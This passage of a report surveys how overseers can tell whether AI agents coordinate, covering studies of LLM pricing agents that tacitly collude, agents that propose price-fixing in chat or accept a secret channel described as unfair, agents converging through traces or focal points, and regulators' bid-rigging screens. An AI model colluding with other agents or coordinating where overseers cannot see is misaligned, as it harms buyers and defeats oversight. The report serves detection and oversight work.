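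Much of the pattern began before any agent had seen a rival's price. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude agents opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. These prices matched because the agents shared a model, not because they coordinated. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers then stayed at 3.00, which earned them less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

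In most other markets with Gemini or Claude, prices fell over roughly the first 30 periods and then stopped changing. Markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because Gemini started highest. But in the markets Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers earned more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, which gave each DeepSeek seller a lead in profit worth 28% of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit.

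A seller punishing an undercut would have lowered its own price to close the gap. After period 30, however, Gemini agents lowered their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18% of the time. Prices stayed high without much enforcement, as in the experiments by Tran and Yu. Lee points out that the seller that led prices up gained least from collusion, so an investigator who looks for the biggest winner will find a follower.

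The differences between individual pairings could be due to chance, since none remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The large differences between single-model markets are better supported. New models will soon make this ranking obsolete, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result for one model holds for another.

### Signals in numbers, and sellers that can talk

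A price is a number, so agents could use it to send a coded message as well as to make an offer. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) looked for such codes in simple two-player games rather than markets. GPT-4o agents chose whether to cooperate, either once or over ten rounds. In some versions, the researchers told each agent to communicate by sending ten numbers per round, with no preset meaning. In others, each agent produced ten numbers for no stated purpose, or the researchers supplied random ones.

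The researchers scored how varied the numbers were, from 0 (every number is the same) to 1 (all possible numbers are equally common). In single-round games with decimal numbers, agents told to communicate scored between 0.39 and 0.54. Agents given no purpose scored about 0.96, almost as high as the random numbers.

Clear patterns appeared only when the instructions asked for communication. A pattern also may not be a code, because an agent that keeps repeating a favourite number would score low too. In two of the single-round games, the numbers barely affected cooperation, and in a third they reduced it when a cooperative agent met a selfish one. These results are poor evidence that agents spontaneously invent numerical codes.

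*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message one another with ten in which they could not. In each session, five buyers and five sellers, mostly GPT-4.1 agents, traded for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90.

When the sellers could send messages, their attempts to collude were much easier to see. Their reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate, and their asking prices were higher and grew more alike. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without. But sellers earn nothing from a high asking price if buyers refuse to pay it, and the sellers that could send messages earned less in total over the 30 rounds, 451 compared with 613, although both figures are uncertain.

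Some agents have proposed price-fixing openly. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three sellers and three buyers had an optional chat channel, and one seller wrote, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". A judging model rated each session for illegal conduct, and between 19% and 75% of sessions scored at least 7 out of 10, depending on the model tested. The post gives no comparable figures without chat, so the results show how willing the agents were to propose price-fixing but not how much difference the proposals made. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) used two other games and offered agents a secret channel described as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

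Sellers that merely follow one another's prices make no such proposals, so an overseer has to use market conditions to decide which markets to examine.

### Where to look first

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied several conditions one at a time and ran each ten times. Most of their sellers ran on one version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Their results are the most direct evidence of where the risk is highest, but they too come only from a small simulated market.

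**Number of sellers.** In theory, more sellers make collusion harder, and Keppo and colleagues report that collusion had almost disappeared with five sellers. However, they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join. Recalculating the competitive price from their demand formula changes the result considerably.

| Sellers | Competitive price for that number | Average price charged | Reported increase over competition | Recalculated increase |
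|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The five-seller markets never settled, so the price given for them is the lowest that any seller charged in the final period, averaged over runs. Three sellers colluded more than two and reached 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. The risk of collusion falls with four or five sellers, but prices stay above the competitive level. Lee's four-seller markets also reached indexes above 0.7 with some models, so a fourth seller offers little protection.

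**Same or different models.** Mixing models is not a reliable safeguard either. Lee's mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger version of their model with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program made more of a difference. Prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level and did not settle.

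Agents cannot respond to past prices they do not see. When one of two sellers lost access to its rival's past prices, the increase over the competitive level fell from 22% to 7%. An overseer who runs the agents can check what each one sees before looking at any prices.

**Patience.** Punishment deters only a seller that cares about future profit. Economists express this with a discount factor, the weight that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If rivals would respond to a cut by charging the competitive price for ever, a seller has no reason to cut when its discount factor is at least

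(profit from cutting − profit from the high price) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

With Lee's numbers, the threshold is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. If rivals had only an even chance of noticing the cut, it would rise to 0.70, so agents need more patience to sustain coordination when their past actions are harder to see.

In the experiments, two sellers told to use a discount factor of 0.95 charged 22% more than the competitive price. Two sellers told to use a factor of zero, which counts only current profit, charged the competitive price, and a pair with one of each charged 10% more than that. A vaguer instruction may not affect prices. When Fish and colleagues told agents that sooner profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685.

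There is little evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes the size of the threat from self-learning algorithms as disputed, and Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced much public data. The most relevant field evidence concerns older pricing software at German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

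An overseer with limited time should therefore start with markets of two or three sellers where every seller uses an agent that can see rivals' past prices and is instructed to maximise long-run profit. Such a market should not get lower priority just because its agents carry different vendors' names.

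## Telling agents that follow each other's traces from agents that are merely alike

Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at 3.00 before seeing a rival's price, so they were merely alike. Overseers rarely get such a clear case, because the agents usually share a model and a type of task and can also see one another's traces. Either fact could explain a match. To tell which one does, an overseer needs to know how often the agents would match without seeing each other's traces, and what pattern following those traces would add.

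### How often models agree when kept apart

The 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It is how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a question, based on 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the models agreed on 42% of shared misses, compared with 13% for random wrong answers.

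Kim and colleagues counted only shared errors because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Likewise, if four agents fix the same bug, it is most likely because the code contained that bug. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice is better evidence of a link between them, although the link may only be a common cause.

Using models from different companies makes agents less alike, but by less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they shared a company or an architecture, but that more accurate models also agreed more, regardless of who made them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

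*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one option was especially tempting. Some of this agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Either cause can raise agreement above chance without any coordination, so an overseer who uses random choice as the benchmark will see coordination almost everywhere.

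### Ants on a bridge

The standard model of trace-following comes from work on ants. *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant* (Deneubourg, Aron and Goss, 1990) described how these ants form trails. In its best-known experiment, a colony reached its food over a bridge that split into two equally long branches. The ants used both branches about equally at first, but later most of them used the same one. Ants lay pheromone, a scented chemical, as they walk, and they tend to follow it. Once a few more ants happened to take one branch, its scent grew stronger and drew still more ants.

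The model gives the probability that the next ant takes branch A:

P(A) = (k + A)<sup>n</sup> / [(k + A)<sup>n</sup> + (k + B)<sup>n</sup>]

A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, and they stand in for the amount of scent. The number k sets how much scent must build up before it makes much difference, and n sets how strongly ants favour the better-marked branch. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella report in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* that simulations matched real ants when k was about 20 and n about 2.

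With those values, an ant on an unmarked bridge takes each branch with probability 0.5. After 10 passages on A and none on B, the next ant takes A with probability 30² / (30² + 20²), or 0.69. After 40 on A and 10 on B, the probability is 60² / (60² + 30²), or 0.80.

A branch's lead, as a share of the traffic, tends to grow only after enough ants have passed. Suppose 12 ants have taken A and 8 have taken B, so that A has 60% of the traffic. The next ant takes A with probability 0.57, so A's share tends to shrink. With 60 passages on A and 40 on B, A's share is again 60%, but the probability is now 0.64 and the share tends to grow. Under the formula, the tipping point is a total of 2k / (n − 1) passages, which is 40 here. If n were 1, the leading branch's share would not tend to grow at any total.

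The original model leaves out evaporation because a trial lasted only about an hour. Traces on a computer can disappear too, when a cache expires or someone tidies a directory. The model can include this if each new passage first removes a fixed fraction of the traces on both branches and then adds one to the branch taken. The total levels off at 1 divided by that fraction, so a lead can sustain itself only if each passage removes less than 2.5% of the traces.

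| Traces lost per passage | Total at which traces level off | Long-run traffic on the favoured branch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50% (neither branch is favoured) |
| 2% | 50 | 80% |
| 1% | 100 | 96% |

These shares come from the formula with k = 20 and n = 2, and they ignore random fluctuations. Agents can keep a habit going indefinitely if they revisit a directory often enough relative to how often someone cleans it.

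### What following predicts

In an invented case, coding agents have to name a directory for their output, and isolated copies of the model choose `out` half the time and `results` the other half. The company runs 100 agents one after another in each of 20 fresh environments. If the agents are merely alike, each environment ends up with roughly 50 of each name, give or take 5. If they follow traces as the ants do, the typical deviation from 50 is about 18, so some environments end up mostly with `out` and others mostly with `results`. It is hard to explain by likeness why agents would agree within an environment but differ between environments.

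This comparison works only where isolated copies choose differently from one another. If 95 out of 100 of them choose `results`, an overseer would expect to see `results` nearly everywhere, whether the agents follow each other's traces or are merely alike. An overseer should therefore look at choices that are arbitrary to the agents, such as names, formats and the order of equivalent steps, even if the concern is about some other behaviour.

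Following traces also makes early accidents last. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes another bridge experiment, in which one branch was twice as long as the other. Colonies usually settled on the short branch when both were open from the start, but the colony stayed on the long one when the short one opened 30 minutes late. Ants that compared the two branches for themselves would have switched. Similarly, history probably matters if agents keep using a clumsy helper script after a better one appears, while agents that start with both scripts and no history choose the better one.

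If agents follow each other's traces, what later agents do should also depend on what earlier ones did. Knowing what the first 20 did in a run will then improve a prediction of what the hundredth will do, even if the overseer already knows how isolated copies behave, whereas it will not if the agents are merely alike. But a common cause that changes over time can produce the same pattern. An outage at noon, for example, might push every afternoon agent towards the same workaround. Agents that could not see the earlier traces are a useful check, because an outage would affect them too.

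Finally, if agents are following each other's traces, the effect should fade as the traces disappear. In the ant model, wiping the bridge clean gives the next ant even odds again. But if the agents merely share a preference because they are copies of the same AI model, cleaning a directory won't change it. The fading may appear only among newly started agents, since an agent that has already read a file still has its contents in its transcript.

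A good fit between the ant formula and a group's behaviour does not show how each agent responds to a trace. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) point out that researchers had fitted the formula to the choices of whole colonies, which several mechanisms could produce. They filmed individual ants in an open arena and estimated the scent at each point from earlier traffic. Each ant turned in proportion to the difference in scent between its left and right, divided by the total scent. This rule resembles n = 1 rather than n = 2, but simulated ants that followed it still formed trails. The proportional response and random variation in the ants' direction of travel were together enough to produce the steeper curve.

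### Termites and the shape of the environment

Termites, the original example of stigmergy, show the risk of mistaking the environment for a message. In Dorigo and colleagues' 2000 account, termites soak soil pellets in pheromone and drop them at random until one heap reaches a critical size. The heap's scent then leads termites to add more pellets, and a pillar grows. *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* notes that researchers had largely credited pheromones with guiding such building.

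In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) tested whether termites need the scent. They gave groups of 50 workers a damp clay disk with two small pillars, along with loose pellets heated to remove any chemical marks. The termites picked up pellets from all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the pillars' tips and around the disk's edge, where no termite had left a mark.

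The tip of a pillar is both its highest and its most sharply curved part. To separate height from curvature, the researchers replaced the pillars with a wall of even height, whose top edge curves most sharply at its two ends. In 7 of 11 trials, the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends. A computer simulation in which building depended only on curvature put material roughly where the termites did.

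Curvature did not easily explain why the termites built at the disk's edge, which was nearly flat. But water evaporated fastest from both the edge and the tips. The researchers showed this by preparing the same dishes without termites and wetting the clay with a sodium bicarbonate solution. As the water evaporated, salt collected in much the same places where the termites had built.

These results are compatible with stigmergy, since each new pellet changes the shape and dampness of the surface that the next termite meets. Facchini and colleagues exclude a role for "cement pheromone" only in the early choice of building sites, and concede that a fresh, damp pellet would be very hard to distinguish from a scented one. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* similarly notes that the supposed pheromones often vary with the water content of the building material. But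 the experiments do change the explanation for where building starts. Termites in separate dishes build in the same places because the dishes have the same shape, which is a common cause.

Software has an equivalent of the salt trial. Before concluding that agents followed one another, an overseer can inspect the environment as it was before any agent arrived. For example, the repository's testing program may already have listed the tests by duration.

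### Groups of language models

Language models follow one another when they can see what others have chosen. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), an account of the published version, reports that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and that nobody told them to agree or to follow the majority. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

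For nearly all the models, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose the first option:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead as a fraction of the group, so 60 agents against 40 gives 0.2. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 1.5, the next agent joins the 60 with probability 0.65, and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, and the lead tends to shrink. The tipping point is β = 1. As in the ant model, a majority grows only when the probability of joining it exceeds its current share.

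Unanimity requires a stronger pull, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. For most models, the pull weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups stop reaching unanimity in any reasonable time at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pull was still well above the level needed for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

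*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to perception. In its tests, models recognised a strong majority, such as 75% against 25%, in groups of every size, but they became worse at noticing a slight majority as the group grew. If so, agents might ignore a slight majority in a long directory listing but follow a strong one. An overseer who examined only the early, evenly mixed part of a run could miss agents starting to follow each other later.

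These experiments don't show how often agents follow each other's traces in ordinary work. The agents in them saw a clean list of other agents' choices and had no other reason to prefer either option. A coding agent that finds a file has its own task to consider, and often has no indication that another agent wrote the file.

Agents can also settle on a convention without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round.

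When agents could choose from the full alphabet, groups consistently settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start. This complicates the predictions above, since separate groups made the same choice even though the agents within them were influencing one another.

The same thing can happen without any initial preference. Offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter they were picking M about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. The small imbalance compounded, and groups tended to settle on M.

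Early accidents did not always last either. When Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 groups in full agreement on the less favoured letter, the groups drifted to the other letter on their own. So lasting accidents and differences between runs are good evidence that agents follow one another, but their absence is weak evidence that they do not.

### The pages left by search queries

Both explanations are still possible for the shop pages from Anthropic's BrowseComp runs. One query that a shop turned into a permanent page began "anonymous 8th grade first blog post exact date october 2006". The query is so specific that a later agent working on the same question could infer that someone had already searched for the answer.

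*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* argues that clusters of such pages could lead agents to converge. But having the same question also leads agents to word their queries alike, and nobody has shown whether later agents converged for that reason or because of the pages.

Comparing agents that found the pages with agents that did not would not isolate the effect of the pages, because the two groups would differ in other ways. An agent that words its queries in the most common way is more likely to find the pages, and it would have resembled the earlier agents even if it had not found them.

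Lütje ran into this problem with the wiki used by OpenAI's agents. Many of those agents added a marker to their posts to identify their round of questions. Among newcomers whose first page had no marker, 40.2% of those that later adopted one had previously requested another page with a marker, compared with 31.7% of those that did not adopt one. Lütje at first interpreted the difference as agents copying the marker from one another, then withdrew that interpretation. The agents chose which pages to open, so whatever led an agent to look at other agents' posts might also have led it to label its own.

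The forum post suggests searching the shops for a benchmark's questions before the first run and again after each later run. These searches would show when the pages appeared, but measuring their effect on the agents also requires running agents that have the same question and cannot reach the pages.

### Building a baseline from isolated runs

Biologists often compare trail-following with random choice, as *The Trail Less Traveled* does in its simulations. That baseline is reasonable for ants facing identical trails, but the baseline for copies of a language model should come from isolated runs.

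The data-store experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues shows how to isolate agents without changing much else. In one control, the researchers removed the store, which also meant changing the instructions and the available commands. In another, they gave each agent a private store with exactly the same commands. When the agents in a pair each held half of a calculation, both reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with a shared store and in none of 50 with private ones. A separately built version of the experiment gave 47 and none. The sharing must explain the difference, since nothing else had changed.

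For the four coding agents, the overseer would give each isolated agent its own copy of the repository as it stood before A started work. An empty directory would be unsuitable because it would lack the original files and layout as well as the traces. The isolated agents also need the same time limit and tools as the original agents.

The model's version and settings should match, and so should the software around it. When Abrahamsson and colleagues repeated their experiment on separately written software, the share of runs in which one model's agents read another agent's entry fell by 28 percentage points. They found that how strictly the software interprets replies and the route requests take to the model could each alter the results.

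The baseline runs should use the same prompt, word for word. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs when the prompt included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only one run when the clause was removed. An overseer who left out such a clause as a harmless detail would be measuring the baseline on agents that behave quite differently.

**Task.** Suppose one task always leads agents to choose X and another always leads them to choose Y. An overseer who pools equal numbers of isolated runs of each task will find an even split and expect two agents to match half the time. But two agents on the same task always match, so the overseer would wrongly suspect them of coordinating. In the package-store case, no model had solved most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An overseer who drew the baseline from ordinary tasks would therefore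 attribute to the board some behaviour that came from agents having a task they could not solve.

With a matched baseline, the overseer can estimate how often independent agents would make the same choice by chance. Suppose the company runs each of the four coding tasks 100 times in isolation, and for every task, 60 agents run the twelve fastest tests, 25 run a second set and 15 run a third. Four independent agents would then all choose the same set with probability 0.60<sup>4</sup> + 0.25<sup>4</sup> + 0.15<sup>4</sup>, or about 13%. If 95 of every 100 isolated agents ran the twelve fastest tests, the probability would be at least 81%. Both figures are far higher than they would be if agents picked randomly from the 300 tests. A match with a 13% probability of occurring by chance justifies more runs and a proper statistical test, but it is far from proof of coordination.

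### What the baseline can miss

An agent that runs alone can still read traces left by earlier agents. If it searches the live web, it can find pages that their queries created. Its choices will then resemble theirs, and the overseer will mistake the effect of those traces for ordinary similarity. To prevent this, the overseer needs a copy of the web saved before the first run, but may not have one.

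The baseline can also include habits that agents learned by interacting during training. OpenAI believes its models learned to improvise message boards through rewards during training. An isolated copy of such a model might create a board even with nobody to read it, and the baseline would then include this habit, although it developed among agents that were reading one another's messages.

Sharing an environment can also change agents' behaviour when none of them reads another's traces. Four agents running tests on one server slow it down, and each might drop the longer tests as a result. Isolated agents on fast servers would run more tests, so an overseer comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that the agents sharing a server had copied a list of tests. To avoid this, the overseer can slow the isolated agents' servers by the same amount.

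The experiments with Q and M also show that an isolated agent's first choice may reveal no preference even though its response to later events is lopsided. Letting isolated agents work for as long as those sharing an environment, while their own files accumulate, gives a fuller baseline, but it still does not show how an agent would react to a file it had not written.

### Agreement that leaves no trace

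Subtracting the baseline can also remove real coordination. Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate may still meet if each goes to the place the other is likely to think of, an obvious choice that economists call a focal point. According to Lütje's review, more than twenty language models can coordinate on focal points, often as well as people do. Models have also coordinated without any communication channel when researchers told them that their counterparts ran on the same model, although they did worse with more than a few interchangeable agents.

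Something similar may have happened on the wiki, where agents proposed four naming schemes that all failed within hours. The format that spread combined four elements that every agent already had in its instructions. Lütje thinks this format had an advantage because each agent could expect the others to know those elements, although it could also have spread because the agents were alike.

Isolation cuts off messages and files, but an agent may still be able to predict what a copy of itself will do. Two isolated agents might both choose `results` because each likes the name, or because each expects its copies to choose it. The logs would be identical in both cases, and there would be no trace to delete. To test whether the agents can coordinate this way, an overseer could ask some isolated agents to choose freely and others to match a copy they cannot see. As a made-up example, suppose 60%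 chose `results` in the free condition and 95% did in the matching condition. This would show that the agents can use a focal point, but not whether they had done so in an earlier run.

Kim and colleagues measured a harm that similar agents can cause without trying to match each other. They simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since firms should often agree about who is unsuited to a job. But the models also make some of the same errors, so an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the others.

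Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. In the hypothetical repository, a reviewing agent built on the same model might approve the twelve tests for the same reason the coding agents chose them. If isolated agents also skip the other 288 tests, separating the four agents will not get those tests run.

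## How regulators screen auctions and prices for collusion

Competition authorities have long faced the same problem as the overseer of the four coding agents. Firms that bid for the same road contract pay similar prices for asphalt and labour, so their bids look alike even when the firms are competing. An authority can rarely isolate the firms to see what each would have bid alone. Economists have therefore developed tests that need only bids or prices, and sometimes cost data.

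### Structural and behavioural screens

A structural screen identifies markets where collusion would be easy, and a behavioural screen identifies conduct that looks collusive. The earlier advice to start with markets where two or three sellers can see one another's past prices was a structural screen.

Public construction in Okinawa, Japan, would have stood out in such a screen. Imhof and Wallimann (2021) explain in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* that the sea made it hard for outside firms to enter the market. Local agencies invited a limited set of firms to bid for each contract, and until January 2006 they told those firms in advance who the others were. The firms met before each tender and agreed on a winner and a price. The rest then submitted cover bids, set high enough to lose.

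Market conditions that make collusion easy do not show that anyone colluded, and suspicious bids can have innocent causes. A screen that finds either one gives regulators a reason to open an investigation, which then has to find other evidence of collusion.

*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) reports that the Swiss competition commission, COMCO, used a screen because it wanted to depend less on whistle-blowers and other informants. COMCO opened an investigation in the See-Gaster region in 2013, mainly because of a statistical analysis of bids from 2004 to 2010. Investigators found that eight firms had met once or twice a month to share out road and engineering contracts. Before each meeting, one firm circulated a table of future contracts, and the others put one star by those they wanted and two by those they wanted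 most. In 2016 COMCO imposed sanctions of more than 5 million francs.

The bids alone could not have revealed the meetings or the table. The analysis also missed two of the eight firms, one because it had not bid for the canton's contracts and the other because it was too small to stand out.

### Two invented tenders

In an invented example, four firms bid for each of two road contracts, and the lowest bid wins.

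| | Tender 1 | Tender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 90, 100, 110, 120 | 112, 120, 121, 122 |
| Mean | 105 | 118.75 |
| Standard deviation | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 12.3% | 3.9% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 10 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 10 | 1 |
| Gap divided by that standard deviation | 1 | 8 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it measures the spread of the bids relative to their size. The last row compares the winner's lead with the spread among the losers. The second tender is more suspicious by both measures.

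Rigging can cause both patterns. Once the firms have chosen a winner, the others need only bid higher, so their bids no longer reflect their costs and tend to bunch together. They also leave a gap between their bids and the winner's to make sure it wins. The See-Gaster cartel generally kept its cover bids at least 2–3% above the designated winner's.

However, a single tender like the second is weak evidence of collusion, because three firms with similar costs and a fourth with a quarry near the site could honestly submit the same bids. An authority would want to see the pattern across many tenders involving the same firms.

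### Rigged bids in three countries

Imhof and Wallimann tested such screens on known cartels. For each group of three firms that had bid together at least three times, they calculated the coefficient of variation of the three bids in each tender, then took the group's median. The table shows the average of those medians.

| | Colluding groups | Competing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, Japan | 1.06% | 3.19% |
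| Turin, Italy | 10.13% | 30.73% |
| Three Swiss cartels | 3.38% | 6.80% |

Bids varied less when auctions were rigged, by a factor of two in Switzerland and three in Italy and Japan, even though the Italian auctions, held in Turin, used different rules. Firms in Turin offered discounts on a maximum price, and the firm whose discount was just below a calculated average won. Colluding firms could therefore gain by offering similar discounts to shift the average. The suspected firms made up about 10% of the bidders and won 80% of the contracts.

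Bid variation differs so much between countries that a fixed threshold would be misleading. Bids from the Swiss cartels varied slightly more than bids from competing firms in Okinawa. Imhof and Wallimann therefore recommend looking for a change within one market, such as a halving of the variation. But other changes in the market may also affect the variation. In Okinawa, the firms submitted the competing bids after the authorities had begun to invite more firms and stopped revealing their names, and these reforms may explain some of the difference from earlier bids.

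Imhof and Wallimann also trained machine-learning programs on 36 statistics of this kind. The best program for each country classified 90% to 95% of groups correctly. Imhof and Wallimann conclude that a firm flagged by their method is 90% likely to belong to a cartel, but this holds only if half of all groups are colluding, as in the balanced samples they used for testing.

The original Italian data contained 1,474 colluding groups and 21,340 competing ones. The best program correctly classified 89.9% of colluding groups and 90.3% of competing ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 1,325 groups in the full data and wrongly flag about 2,070, so only 39% of the flagged groups would be colluding.

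### When only some of the bidders collude

One honest bid can hide a cartel from these screens. Suppose a fifth firm that knows nothing of the cartel bids 130 in the second tender. The coefficient of variation rises from 3.9% to 5.3%, and the ratio of the gap to the losers' standard deviation falls from 8 to 1.7.

Wallimann and colleagues deal with this by calculating each statistic for every group of three or four bids in a tender. A tender with five bids has five groups of four, one of which is the original cartel, with its ratio of 8. They then feed the highest, lowest and average values across the groups into a machine-learning program.

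A method that classifies tenders using groups of bids was tested on a cartel in the canton of Ticino, where all the road builders had rigged every public tender for more than five years. The test added simulated honest bids to the rigged tenders. With three added bids, an older method based on two fixed thresholds recognised only 15% of the rigged tenders. The method using groups of bids classified between 77% and 86% of all tenders correctly, and adding more honest bids did not make it less accurate.

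The method did less well on real tenders in which outsiders bid alongside members of See-Gaster or another Swiss cartel. It was right in 67% to 84% of cases, compared with 61% to 77% for statistics calculated from whole tenders, and its accuracy fell as the share of outside bids rose. This is probably because cartels adapt to outsiders. The See-Gaster firms sometimes agreed to compete for a contract because too many outsiders wanted it.

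Screening electricity markets is also difficult because collusion in one market can leave traces in another. The two cases in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) come from Italy, where producers sell most power a day ahead and the grid operator buys the rest shortly before delivery, at higher prices.

On Sundays and holidays between May and October 2010, four generating units with three owners were the only ones running in part of Campania. The owners asked such high prices in the day-ahead market that nobody bought from them. The grid operator then had to buy from at least one of them at the last minute, and they took turns supplying it. Last-minute prices averaged two and a half times the day-ahead price, but last-minute power normally costs more, so this did not arouse suspicion, and it was an anonymous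 tip that exposed the cartel.

Proz and Huber therefore added statistics from the day-ahead market, such as how many offers producers made and how much power they offered. When the data covered only the colluding units' last-minute offers, the extra statistics raised accuracy from 61% to 79% in Campania and from 90% to 96% in Brindisi, the second case. When the data covered all suppliers in the area, the method based on groups of bids was already at least 98% accurate in each case, and the extra statistics did not help.

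These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a new cartel. The smaller Campania test had only 37 tenders, with a quarter used for testing in each round. The programs were also trained and tested on tenders from the same cartels, so they may have learned to recognise particular months rather than collusion.

### Testing bids against costs

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived two conditions that competing firms' bids should meet once an analyst controls for costs.

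To test whether firms bid independently, the analyst predicts each bid from factors such as the firm's distance from the site and how busy it is, then examines the prediction errors. If the bids are independent, firm B should be no more likely to bid above its prediction when firm A does. When two firms' errors rise and fall together over many contracts, the firms may be coordinating their bids.

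Under the condition Bajari and Ye call exchangeability, competing firms should respond to their rivals' costs in the same way, whoever the rivals are. If firm A bids lower when firm B is close to the site, it should bid lower by the same amount when firm C is equally close and everything else is the same. If A lowers its bids when C is close but not when B is, A may have an arrangement with B.

They applied the tests to road-surfacing contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. Most firms passed, but two pairs failed at least one test. Both pairs included the largest firm in the market, whose owner had been sentenced to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s.

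The next check favored competition. Bajari and Ye asked two industry experts for plausible profit margins, then calculated the margins the bids implied under competition and under collusion by either pair of firms. The margins under collusion were much higher than the experts thought plausible, and the calculated probability of competition was close to 1. The experts ran firms in the industry, so they may have had a reason to quote low margins. Bajari and Ye do not treat the result as proof, but it shows that competition can be the better explanation despite a failed test and a criminal record.

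The tests can also miss real cartels. Wallimann and colleagues report that when another researcher applied the tests to the Ticino cartel, they missed many of the colluding pairs, while the simpler spread screens worked well.

### Missing bids

Regulators can also check whether a firm's bids make sense if it cares only about its own profit on the contract. In the second invented tender, the winner bid 112 when the next bid was 120, so it could have charged 119 and still won. A competing firm might bid lower than necessary once, because it cannot see the other bids. If winners did so year after year, they would be giving up money for no obvious reason.

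Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found this pattern in Japan, in about 7,000 municipal auctions and 78,000 national ones. For every bid, they calculated

margin = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

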